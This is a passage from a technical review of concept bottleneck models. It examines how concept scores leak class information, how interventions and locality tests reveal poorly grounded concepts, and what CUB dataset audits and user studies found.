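Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues gave each example three independent yes-or-no properties and set the class by whether at least two were present. They gave a jointly trained bottleneck model only two of the three properties as concepts. Half the examples have exactly one of these two, and their class depends entirely on the missing property. A rule that uses only the true values of these two concepts therefore cannot exceed 75% accuracy (the paper gives a limit of about 83%, which is too high). The bottleneck model exceeded 90%,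 and each of its two concept scores also partly predicted the missing property.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared soft models, whose rule receives scores between 0 and 1, with hard models, whose rule receives only yes-or-no values. The table gives the paper's results on CUB in per cent. The first column is the share of images for which the model gets all 112 concepts right.

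| Model | All concepts right | Class right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, with linked concepts | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never got every concept right, yet it classified birds better than any other model in the table. Havasi and colleagues conclude that its scores must leak the class. The numbers alone do not prove this, because a rule can still give the right class when a few of the 112 concepts are wrong. However, the model's response to corrections, described below, supports their conclusion.

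### Measures of leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted scores ĉ add about the class y when the true concepts c are already known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example with equal numbers of trucks and cars, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the scores remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

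The method estimates the two entropies by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts and the scores together, then comparing their average losses. In tests on synthetic data with controlled leakage, the leakage estimates fell along with the actual leakage in nearly all settings. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and the result depended on the type of classifier.

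This measure cannot detect leakage on CUB. After the usual majority vote, every species has its own combination of concepts, so the true concepts already determine the class. H(y | c) is therefore zero, and so is the measured leakage, even for a model whose rule works only because its scores carry a code for the class.

Measures for single concepts avoid this problem. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the class, compared with its true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. The shoebox classifier, whose "left shoe" score depended on whether the right shoe was present, had leakage of this kind. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both measures for four designs, with one training run each:

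| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Low leakage therefore does not show that the displayed scores decide the class.

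Debole and colleagues use prediction accuracy instead of entropy. They rank the concepts from the weakest to the strongest correlation between their true values and the class, then measure how much better the learned concepts predict the class than the true ones do. If learned concepts that should be irrelevant predict the class well, they leak. None of these measures can detect every misuse of a concept. In a reasoning shortcut, for example, a score can consistently stand for the wrong thing without carrying any extra information.

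### Concept embedding models

Some models give the decision rule more than one number per concept on purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced the best-known design. For each concept, it works as follows:

1. The network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for the case that the concept is present and v⁻ for the case that it is absent.
2. A small scoring function turns the two vectors into a score p between 0 and 1, which the user sees.
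3. The rule receives the mixture p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻.

Both v⁺ and v⁻ can differ from image to image, so the score does not determine the mixture. Suppose a truck and a car both have a wheels score of 0.9 and v⁻ is (0, 0) for both, but v⁺ is (0, 1) for the truck and (1, 0) for the car. The rule receives (0, 0.9) for the truck and (0.9, 0) for the car, so it can distinguish them. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues found that the displayed scores of such models do not reproduce the models' predictions.

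Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report that these models match or exceed the accuracy of ordinary networks and gain more from corrected concepts than standard bottleneck models. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models may be less interpretable than standard bottleneck models because their longer vectors can allow more leakage.

### Correcting scores as a test

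Interventions can show whether the displayed scores affect the class. If we set wheels to 0 and ears to 1 in the toy photograph, the scores become (0, 0.6, 1) and the logits become

truck: 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 1 = −1.4

cat: −2 × 0 − 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 1 = 2.4

so the prediction changes from truck to cat. For a linear rule with known weights, this experiment is only arithmetic. It is more informative for a model that passes vectors or other hidden information to the rule. If changing the scores never changes the class, something else decides it.

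Correcting concept scores can also reveal that a model encodes the class in them. In the model that scores wheels at 0.83 for cars and 0.87 for trucks, replacing a car's score with the true value of 1 raises the margin from −2 to 15, so the model classifies the car as a truck. Correcting the scores for every photograph lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though every concept score is then right.

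Havasi and colleagues saw the same effect in real models. On CUB and on hospital records, soft models with sequential or joint training quickly got worse as more concepts were corrected, and they still misclassified examples after receiving every true concept. Models with independent training or hard scores improved.

The order of the corrections affects how quickly a model improves. For example, if the toy classifier scores a truck at 0.1 for wheels, 0.3 for metallic and 0.6 for ears, the margin of truck over cat is 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.6 = −2.0, so the model predicts cat.

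| Concept corrected first | New margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels, to 1 | 1.6 | truck |
| Metallic, to 1 | −0.6 | cat |
| Ears, to 0 | 1.0 | truck |

Correcting the wheels score helps most because it is furthest from its true value, but the user does not know this in advance. A user who started with the most uncertain score, or with the one that has the largest weight, would correct ears first. Shin, Jo and colleagues studied such choices in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). In a strict bottleneck model, the order can change accuracy only until every concept is corrected, because the rule then receives the same scores whatever the order. Curves of accuracy against the number of corrections are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same order and corrected the same units. On CUB, people usually correct a whole group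 at once, such as all the wing colours.

A gain after correction does not rule out leakage. In the example with two vectors, when the wheels score is corrected from 0.9 to 1, the rule receives (0, 1) for the truck and (1, 0) for the car. These vectors still contain the hidden information, so the model can benefit from corrected concepts and still use a code.

A stricter test is to correct all the concepts and compare the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. In this example, trucks and cars have the same true concepts, so a model that used only those concepts could not exceed 50%, but the model with two vectors still reaches 100%.

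On CUB, gains after correction are also hard to interpret because the "true" values describe the species, not the photograph. Havasi and colleagues point out that a corrected concept can supply information that the image lacks, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Supplying all 112 values is practically the same as giving the model the species label.

### The dispute over remedies

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect and try to prevent it. Independent training doesn't reward encoding extra information in the concept scores, because the decision rule is trained only on true concept labels, which are 0 or 1. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues go further by drawing yes-or-no concept values according to the predicted probabilities, classifying each draw, and averaging the results over 200 draws.

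Ordinary hard models predict each concept separately, so they can produce impossible combinations such as fur and scales. The model with linked concepts predicts each concept from the image and the concepts predicted before it. On CUB, this brought its class accuracy to within one percentage point of the best soft model's and raised the share of images with all concepts correct to 81.4%. The comparison slightly favours the hard models, because they use a small neural network to decide the class, while the soft models use a linear rule.

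Hard scores reduce leakage but do not eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through a set of digit images and used the side each image fell on as a meaningless "concept". The table shows how well these concepts predicted whether a digit was even.

| Random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

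None of these remedies helps when the list of concepts is too short to determine the class. For that case, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns by itself. Another small network estimates these values from the named concepts, so the user can also compute a prediction without the side channel. Comparing the two predictions gives a completeness score:

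C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Completeness is the share of the available information about the class that the concepts contain. For example, with equally many trucks, cars and cats, identifying the class takes 1.58 bits. The toy concepts separate cats from the rest but not trucks from cars, so they provide 0.92 bits, which gives a completeness of 0.58.

In their experiments, the side channel recovered the accuracy that the hard model had lost, and corrections still worked. Mahinpei and colleagues had earlier added one free unit to a jointly trained soft model that was missing a concept, but the unit did not reliably learn that concept, and the named scores still leaked information about it.

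*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so eliminating leakage lowers accuracy. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for the missing concepts and each named concept keeps its own part of the representation, which a correction can change without destroying the rest.

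To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training objective the class loss computed with all named concepts set to their true values. This term trains the rule to combine correct concepts with whatever else the model passes on. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, minimizing this term maximizes the useful extra information. One assumption is the other condition, that corrections affect only the concept's own part, so the proof does not establish it. For that condition, the paper relies on the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions.

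The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. A hybrid model with 22 concept units and 500 unnamed units, trained with the extra term, classified 73.3% of the images correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck model. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. Corrections steadily improved the hybrid model trained with the extra term, but had little effect on models with many unnamed units trained without it.

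Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which concepts had the five largest weights for each class in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts matched, almost as many as between two independent models with different random starting points (4.5). Without the extra term, the average was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid model uses the concepts much as the independent model does, and asks why only one of them should count as interpretable.

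One answer is that the displayed concepts determine the class in the independent model but not in the hybrid. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 true concepts, so part of the hybrid's accuracy must come from the unnamed units. Comparing the five largest weights does not measure the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. In the "frying" example, 307 small contributions were enough to change the predicted class.

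The concept scores of a strict bottleneck model fully determine what it predicts, including its mistakes, even if the concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, but this confuses explaining a prediction with explaining why a bird belongs to its species, which an incomplete list cannot do. Someone who needs to check a rule before using it may prefer a strict bottleneck model even if it is less accurate. The hybrid model is better for a user who mainly wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them.

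The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Havasi and colleagues also let extra information reach the rule, but keep it in a separate channel that the user can switch off. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly accepts controlled leakage about the class when concepts are missing, but always rejects leakage between concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside the concern that leaked information may include accidental correlations, arguing that this problem affects all neural networks.

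### Signs of a missing concept

Developers may not know that their list of concepts is incomplete. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for contradictions between the known concepts that a hidden concept could explain. Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. If the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

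The method finds directions for the known concepts with a bottleneck model and unnamed directions with a sparse autoencoder. It also trains an ordinary network to predict the class from the same embeddings. The similarity of two directions q and d is then

s(q, d) = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq × dᵀFd)

The similarity s is a cosine in which the matrix F gives more weight to directions that affect the ordinary network's prediction near its decision boundary. An unnamed direction d frustrates two known concepts q₁ and q₂ if s(q₁, q₂) and the product s(q₁, d) × s(q₂, d) have opposite signs. If the two distances have a similarity of −0.5 with each other, and −0.6 and −0.7 with depth, the product is +0.42, so depth frustrates them with a strength of 0.42.

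Parisini and colleagues simulated a round world and a flat world 50 times each, with depth as the hidden concept. Frustration was significantly higher in the round world (p = 0.005), but the difference was not significant in a version that used ordinary cosines (p = 0.12). They also report detecting frustration in language and image models, where adding the missing concept changed the relationships among the known concepts.

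A low value can occur even when the list is incomplete. In the flat world, depth also helps determine the class, but it does not affect the two distances, so leaving it off the list causes no contradiction. The method also needs a non-linear network. If the logit is linear with gradient g, F is a multiple of g gᵀ, and every similarity s(q, d) is the sign of (q · g)(d · g). The sign of d · g then appears twice in the product and cancels, so the product always equals s(q₁, q₂) and no pair is frustrated.

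### Whether displayed concepts help people decide

Even if the displayed concepts fully determine the class, people may not make better decisions with them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people assigned photographs to one of two sparrow species, using concepts such as "striped chest".

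Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The model was right about eight of them and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone, to see the model's prediction, to see the prediction and six concepts, or to see both and be able to change the concepts. The table gives their accuracy.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
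| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw the concepts did significantly better than people who worked alone, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the prediction. The concepts did help with emails that the model had misclassified, where accuracy was 68% with fixed concepts and 55% with only the prediction.

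Participants changed a larger share of the wrongly detected concepts than of the correct ones, both for sparrows (33% against 5%) and for emails (22% against 9%), where it is less clear whether a concept is present. They classified sparrows more accurately when they had changed at least one concept (88%) than when they had not (79%), but for emails there was no such difference.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, accuracy among the rest rose to 86%, just significantly above the 79% for the prediction alone (p = 0.049). Their claim that interactive concepts outperform an unexplained prediction depends on this comparison, which is no longer between randomly assigned groups. Those who remained may have been more motivated. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the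 same exclusion made no difference for emails. But extra effort may help more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

The conditions also favoured the model. It had only two classes and six concepts, and its two stages were trained independently. For the sparrows, the researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. When asked whether the model could outperform a novice, people who changed concepts themselves gave it lower ratings than people who saw only its prediction.

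## Testing whether concept scores respond to the concept in the image

Suppose a classifier distinguishes curlews from plovers by the rule "curlew if the beak is curved", but its curved-beak score responds to the curlew's streaked brown body. The model follows its rule exactly and classifies every bird correctly, and leakage measures do not detect the problem. Painting over the beak reveals it, because the score does not change.

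Researchers first noticed that some concept scores depend on the wrong parts of an image by using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that a score depends on. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), the map for a wing concept covered the entire bird, and the map for leg colour missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps, whatever body part they described. These examples came from a few images, and the 2021 paper cautions that saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models. Later work measured how often the problem occurs.

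### Hiding the part

The most direct test is to hide the part of the image that shows the concept and recompute the score. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing the head from a photograph of a bird with a grey forehead lowered the model's probability for "grey forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

A larger fall in the beak score would not have proved that the score was grounded, since hiding any part of a photograph can change a network's output. The test therefore needs a control that hides an unrelated part, such as the tail. A grounded beak score should fall when the beak is hidden and stay about the same when the tail is hidden.

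Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, call a concept's local region the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present. A model respects locality if pixels outside this region do not affect the score. They measure violations in three ways:

- Locality leakage keeps the region fixed and changes all other pixels in whatever way moves the score most. Despite its name, it does not measure information about the class.
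- Locality intervention compares an image with others in the dataset that have the same true value for the concept, and takes the largest difference in score.
- Locality masking covers either the concept's own region or that of an unrelated concept, and records the average change in score for each.

One test of locality leakage used generated pictures of triangles and squares, where the shape in one place gives no clue to the shape in another. All the networks predicted the concepts perfectly, but changes outside the relevant place moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Neither a penalty on large weights nor adversarial training brought the figure below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

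Locality intervention fell as the training data covered more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for both CUB and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes). However, this measure compares different photographs, so some of the difference may come from the concept's own region, for example if the beak is blurred in one photograph.

The masking results below cover standard bottleneck models, label-free models and concept embedding models (which pass one vector for each concept to the decision rule).

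| Pictures and model | Change with own region hidden | Change with unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB, standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On CUB, it made almost no difference which part of the bird was missing. The paper's text reports a 4.7% gap for the standard model, but the two changes in its table differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

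The standard model did nearly as well on the shapes as a perfect detector would. A perfect detector would give a blank space the same "square" score whatever shape was there before, so its average change would be 0.5 if the original scores were 0 and 1 equally often. Yet the standard model had a locality leakage of 1.0, the worst possible. Leakage is measured with an adversarial search for the most damaging change, which may never occur in practice, so the two measures can give different results for the same network.

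Raman and colleagues consider concept embedding models promising because their locality leakage on the shapes was lower, at 0.72, but the masking results suggest otherwise. Masking an unrelated shape changed these models' scores almost as much as masking the relevant one, and on CUB, masking any part of the image hardly changed the scores. Low leakage is useful only if a concept's score also responds to changes in the part of the image that shows the concept.

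Correlations between concepts explain how a score can be accurate without its own evidence. Suppose ten other concepts are each present in 30% of images, and whenever one of them is present, the wings are brown 95% of the time. By a formula that Raman and colleagues derive, a predictor that never uses the wings can have an error of at most

0.05 + (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 0.08

The second term is the chance that none of the ten concepts is present, if they occur independently.

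### Where the score peaks

Another test checks whether the evidence for a score comes from the right part of the image. Grad-CAM, a common method, makes a heat map from the network's last grid of features, weighting each feature by how strongly the score depends on it. Huang and colleagues cropped each photograph to the bird and used a variant of Grad-CAM. They drew a box of 90 × 90 pixels around the map's highest point and counted a hit if the box contained the marked body part.

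Standard bottleneck models scored between 11.7% and 26.2%, depending on the underlying network. If the images measured the usual 224 × 224 pixels, a box around a random point would contain a given body part up to 16% of the time, so the worst of these models did no better than chance.

The result also depends on the heat-map method. Alshami and colleagues measured the share of the heat map that falls inside the marked region. For the same type of bottleneck model on CUB, this share was 28% with Grad-CAM, 65% with its variant Guided Grad-CAM, and 22% with a third method. On Pascal-Part, which has smaller parts, all the models scored between 5% and 10%. An evenly spread map would score the percentage of the image that the part covers, so a low score for a tiny part may still be better than chance.

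Even a perfect heat map would not show whether a beak score distinguishes curved beaks from straight ones. To test this kind of distinction, Alshami and colleagues used SUB, a set of generated bird pictures with one attribute replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is below chance, and correctly rejected the old one in 50% to 61%. Most of the models had concept accuracies of 95% or 96% on ordinary CUB images. Some of the drop may come from the switch to generated pictures, but the results are consistent with the models having memorized which attributes go together in each species.

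### What CUB's labels reward

The usual CUB labels encourage this kind of memorization. They are set by majority vote within each species, so all images of a species have the same 112 concept labels. A model that recognizes the species could reach 100% concept accuracy by looking up the labels in a 200-row table, without checking the beak or wings in the image. The labels also penalize a model for leaving out parts that the photograph does not show.

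In an October 2026 audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels agreed with each image's original annotations on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that the worker was certain about raised agreement to just 84% and discarded almost half of the pairs. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked a concept as present that the species label marks as absent. This happens when only a minority of the species, such as the females, has the attribute, or when the worker made a mistake. In the other disagreements, an attribute typical of the species was often hidden or too small to see.

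Standard bottleneck models and concept embedding models agree with the species labels on about 95% of pairs. The audit concludes that a model can exceed 82% by this much only by using cues to the species. This is probably right, but 82% is not a strict limit, because a single worker annotated each image and a more careful observer might agree with the majority more often. Stronger evidence comes from another result in the audit, where Saralajew and colleagues compared the same models' predictions with the annotations of each image. Accuracy was 81%, about what one would get by copying the species labels.

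Similar problems occur outside CUB. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) trained models on chest x-rays. When all images in a class shared the same concept labels, the saliency maps of all concepts looked very similar. When each image had its own labels, the models used distinct features for different concepts, although some of these features still lay outside the marked regions.

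### How far the concepts identify a species

Saralajew and colleagues trained three types of classifier on the true concept labels of each image, without the image, to estimate how accurate a model could be if it used only the annotated concepts. The best, a small neural network, correctly identified 37.5% of the test birds. Reported accuracies for common bottleneck models exceed 70%.

The 37.5% figure is a reference point, not an upper limit. The classifiers learned from labels with many mistakes, and they would identify more birds with cleaner labels for the same concepts. The labels also record only yes or no, whereas an image model can detect whether a yellow belly is pale or bright, which is legitimate evidence about the concept. Accuracy above 70% therefore does not prove that a model misuses its concepts, but the source of the additional information still needs explaining.

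The class may depend on more than the displayed scores. To test this, the audit fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to these scores and compared its accuracy with the model's.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on displayed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding, per species | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Concept embedding, per image | 67.5% | 52.2% |
| Standard bottleneck, per species | 72.6% | 69.0% |
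| Standard bottleneck, per image | 58.2% | 57.2% |

A probe on the concept embedding model's internal vectors came within two points of the model's own accuracy, so those vectors contain the missing information. The audit interprets the standard model's 3.6-point gap as a sign that this model also depends on something besides its concepts. But a strict bottleneck has no other path to the class, so the gap more likely reflects how the probe was fitted. Probe fitting could also account for part of the 7-point gap in the first row. The 15-point gap with per-image labels is much stronger evidence that a model depends on more than its concepts.

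Thresholding the scores at the usual cut-off hardly helped with per-species labels. A probe on the standard model's yes-or-no values still reached 68.5%, because the scores of a model that reproduces the species labels carry information about the class even without fine differences between them.

### Four ways for class information to enter

The audit names four design choices that can let class information into the scores, and a restricted alternative to each:

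- The receptive field is the area of the image that can influence a feature. In a ResNet it covers most of the picture, so a wing score can depend on the head. In a BagNet, each feature depends only on a small square patch.
- Most models compute all concepts from one shared embedding, which encourages their scores to rise together. The alternative is a separate vector for each concept.
- Most models compute scores as dot products, which also depend on the length of the embedding. The alternative is cosine similarity.
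- Joint training adjusts the scores to separate the species. The alternative trains them on concept labels alone.

Saralajew and colleagues then varied three of these choices in one model design, using cosine similarity throughout. A probe measured how much information about the species the concept scores contained. All models in the table used per-species labels.

| Area seen by each feature | Vectors | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
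|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the image | separate | concepts | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | separate | concepts | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | separate | concepts | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | separate | concepts | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | separate | joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| Most of the image | shared | concepts | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | shared | concepts | 77.2% | 20.6% |

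Restricting the features to patches of 33 × 33 pixels had the largest effect, reducing the probe's accuracy from 72% to 43%. Joint training raised it to 55% and made the concept predictions much worse. These two results support the audit's explanation, but the results for shared vectors do not, because sharing reduced the information about the species. The researchers attribute this reduction to the cosine rule, since one vector cannot point in the directions of many concepts at once.

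In a separate experiment with a standard bottleneck model, differences in vector length accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the model's scores. Fixing all lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell by only about one point.

The drop from 72% to 43% may also have other causes. A BagNet differs from a ResNet in more than its receptive field, and small patches remove legitimate evidence, such as the overall shape of a wing. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also note that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support, but the two figures come from different kinds of label. When they trained the restricted model on per-image labels, the probe reached only 25%.

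### The head as a stand-in for wings and tail

Restricting the receptive field lets researchers trace each score to the patch that produced it, without a heat map. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often this patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct body part. They counted only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted.

| Body part | Trained on per-species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
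|---|---|---|
| Head and beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With per-species labels, the model mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines all the labels. With small patches, a score cannot combine evidence from the whole bird, but it can still come from the wrong patch.

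Training on per-image labels reduced the problem but did not solve it. In a stricter test, the researchers took pairs of concepts with the same description, such as the same colour on two body parts, and checked whether the patch was closer to the correct part than to the other. The model trained on per-species labels succeeded 51.9% of the time and the model trained on per-image labels 56.9%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

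They also blurred the body part each concept describes in the models trained on per-species labels. In the restricted model, whose scores range from −1 to 1, this lowered the concept's score by 0.44 on average. Blurring a random area lowered it by about 0.08, but blurring an unrelated body part lowered it by about 0.28, so a large share of the drop was not specific to the concept. When their own part was blurred, scores for head concepts fell by 0.76 and scores for other concepts by only 0.14.

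The concept embedding model's scores range from 0 to 1. Blurring the relevant part lowered them by just 0.034, and blurring an unrelated part lowered them by 0.031. Yet hiding the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and a user could not have told why from the scores.

### Attempts to tie concepts to image regions

Huang and colleagues suspected that averaging the features over the whole image before predicting the concepts caused the fault. They replaced the average with 2,000 part prototypes, as in ProtoPNet, and computed each concept from the prototypes' highest similarities. This raised the hit rate in their box test to between 30% and 47%. Adding three training terms raised it to between 42% and 71%. Two keep the deep features aligned with positions in the image, and the third pulls concepts of the same body part toward the same location. Species accuracy stayed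 about the same or improved, and training requires no marked locations.

The gain did not carry over to a later comparison. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured a hit rate of 27.6% on CUB for the same prototype model and 56.2% for a standard bottleneck model. They used a different underlying network, a different heat-map method and a looser definition of a hit. Hit rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, and an improvement in one set-up may disappear in another.

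Models without human concept labels have the same problem. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns one prototype per concept, uses CLIP to find the patches that match the concept's name, and adds a localization loss that moves the evidence for the score towards those patches. After the relevant part was blacked out in CUB images, the concept score kept 79% of its value on average, compared with 87% for the original label-free model and 90% for VLG-CBM. This is an improvement, but most of the score still did not depend on the part. Species accuracy was 75.2%, between the other two models' 73.2% and 76.5%.

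Other designs fix in advance where the evidence for a concept may come from. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each concept to a body part and computes its score from that part's features. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) divides an image into segments, matches each segment to a stored prototype, and gives the segment that prototype's concepts. A person can view every prototype next to its concepts and check whether they belong together. However, the method depends on good segments. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the model treats each bird photograph in CUB as a single segment, so it cannot tie a concept to the beak.

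Yan and colleagues obtained the highest hit rates by training on marked regions. Their model computes a map for each concept and averages it to get the score. Training rewards positive evidence inside the marked region and penalizes it outside. It also blurs the region and, separately, other parts of the same image, and rewards the model if blurring the region lowers the score more. The hit rate on CUB was 98.4%. With concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images, the model beat every other method on all six datasets that had marked regions.

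Without the three region terms, the same model had a hit rate of 17.8% on CUB. Its species accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 85.9% with them, and its concept predictions were equally good, so the usual accuracy figures would not have shown the difference in hit rate.

The high hit rate is partly to be expected, since the model was trained on the kind of regions used to test it. Yan and colleagues therefore also removed parts in a way that was not used in training. When the concept's own region was removed, scores fell by 0.20 standard deviations on the dataset with the weakest response and by 3.26 on the one with the strongest. Removing other regions lowered scores by at most 0.21.

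A hit also shows only that the model used the right part of the image. A concept's score can peak exactly on the beak and still be a poor guide to whether the beak is curved. On CUB, the model's mean average precision for concepts was 32%, the best of the models compared. A value of 100% would mean that, for every concept, all images with the concept scored higher than all images without it. Noisy labels may explain part of the shortfall.
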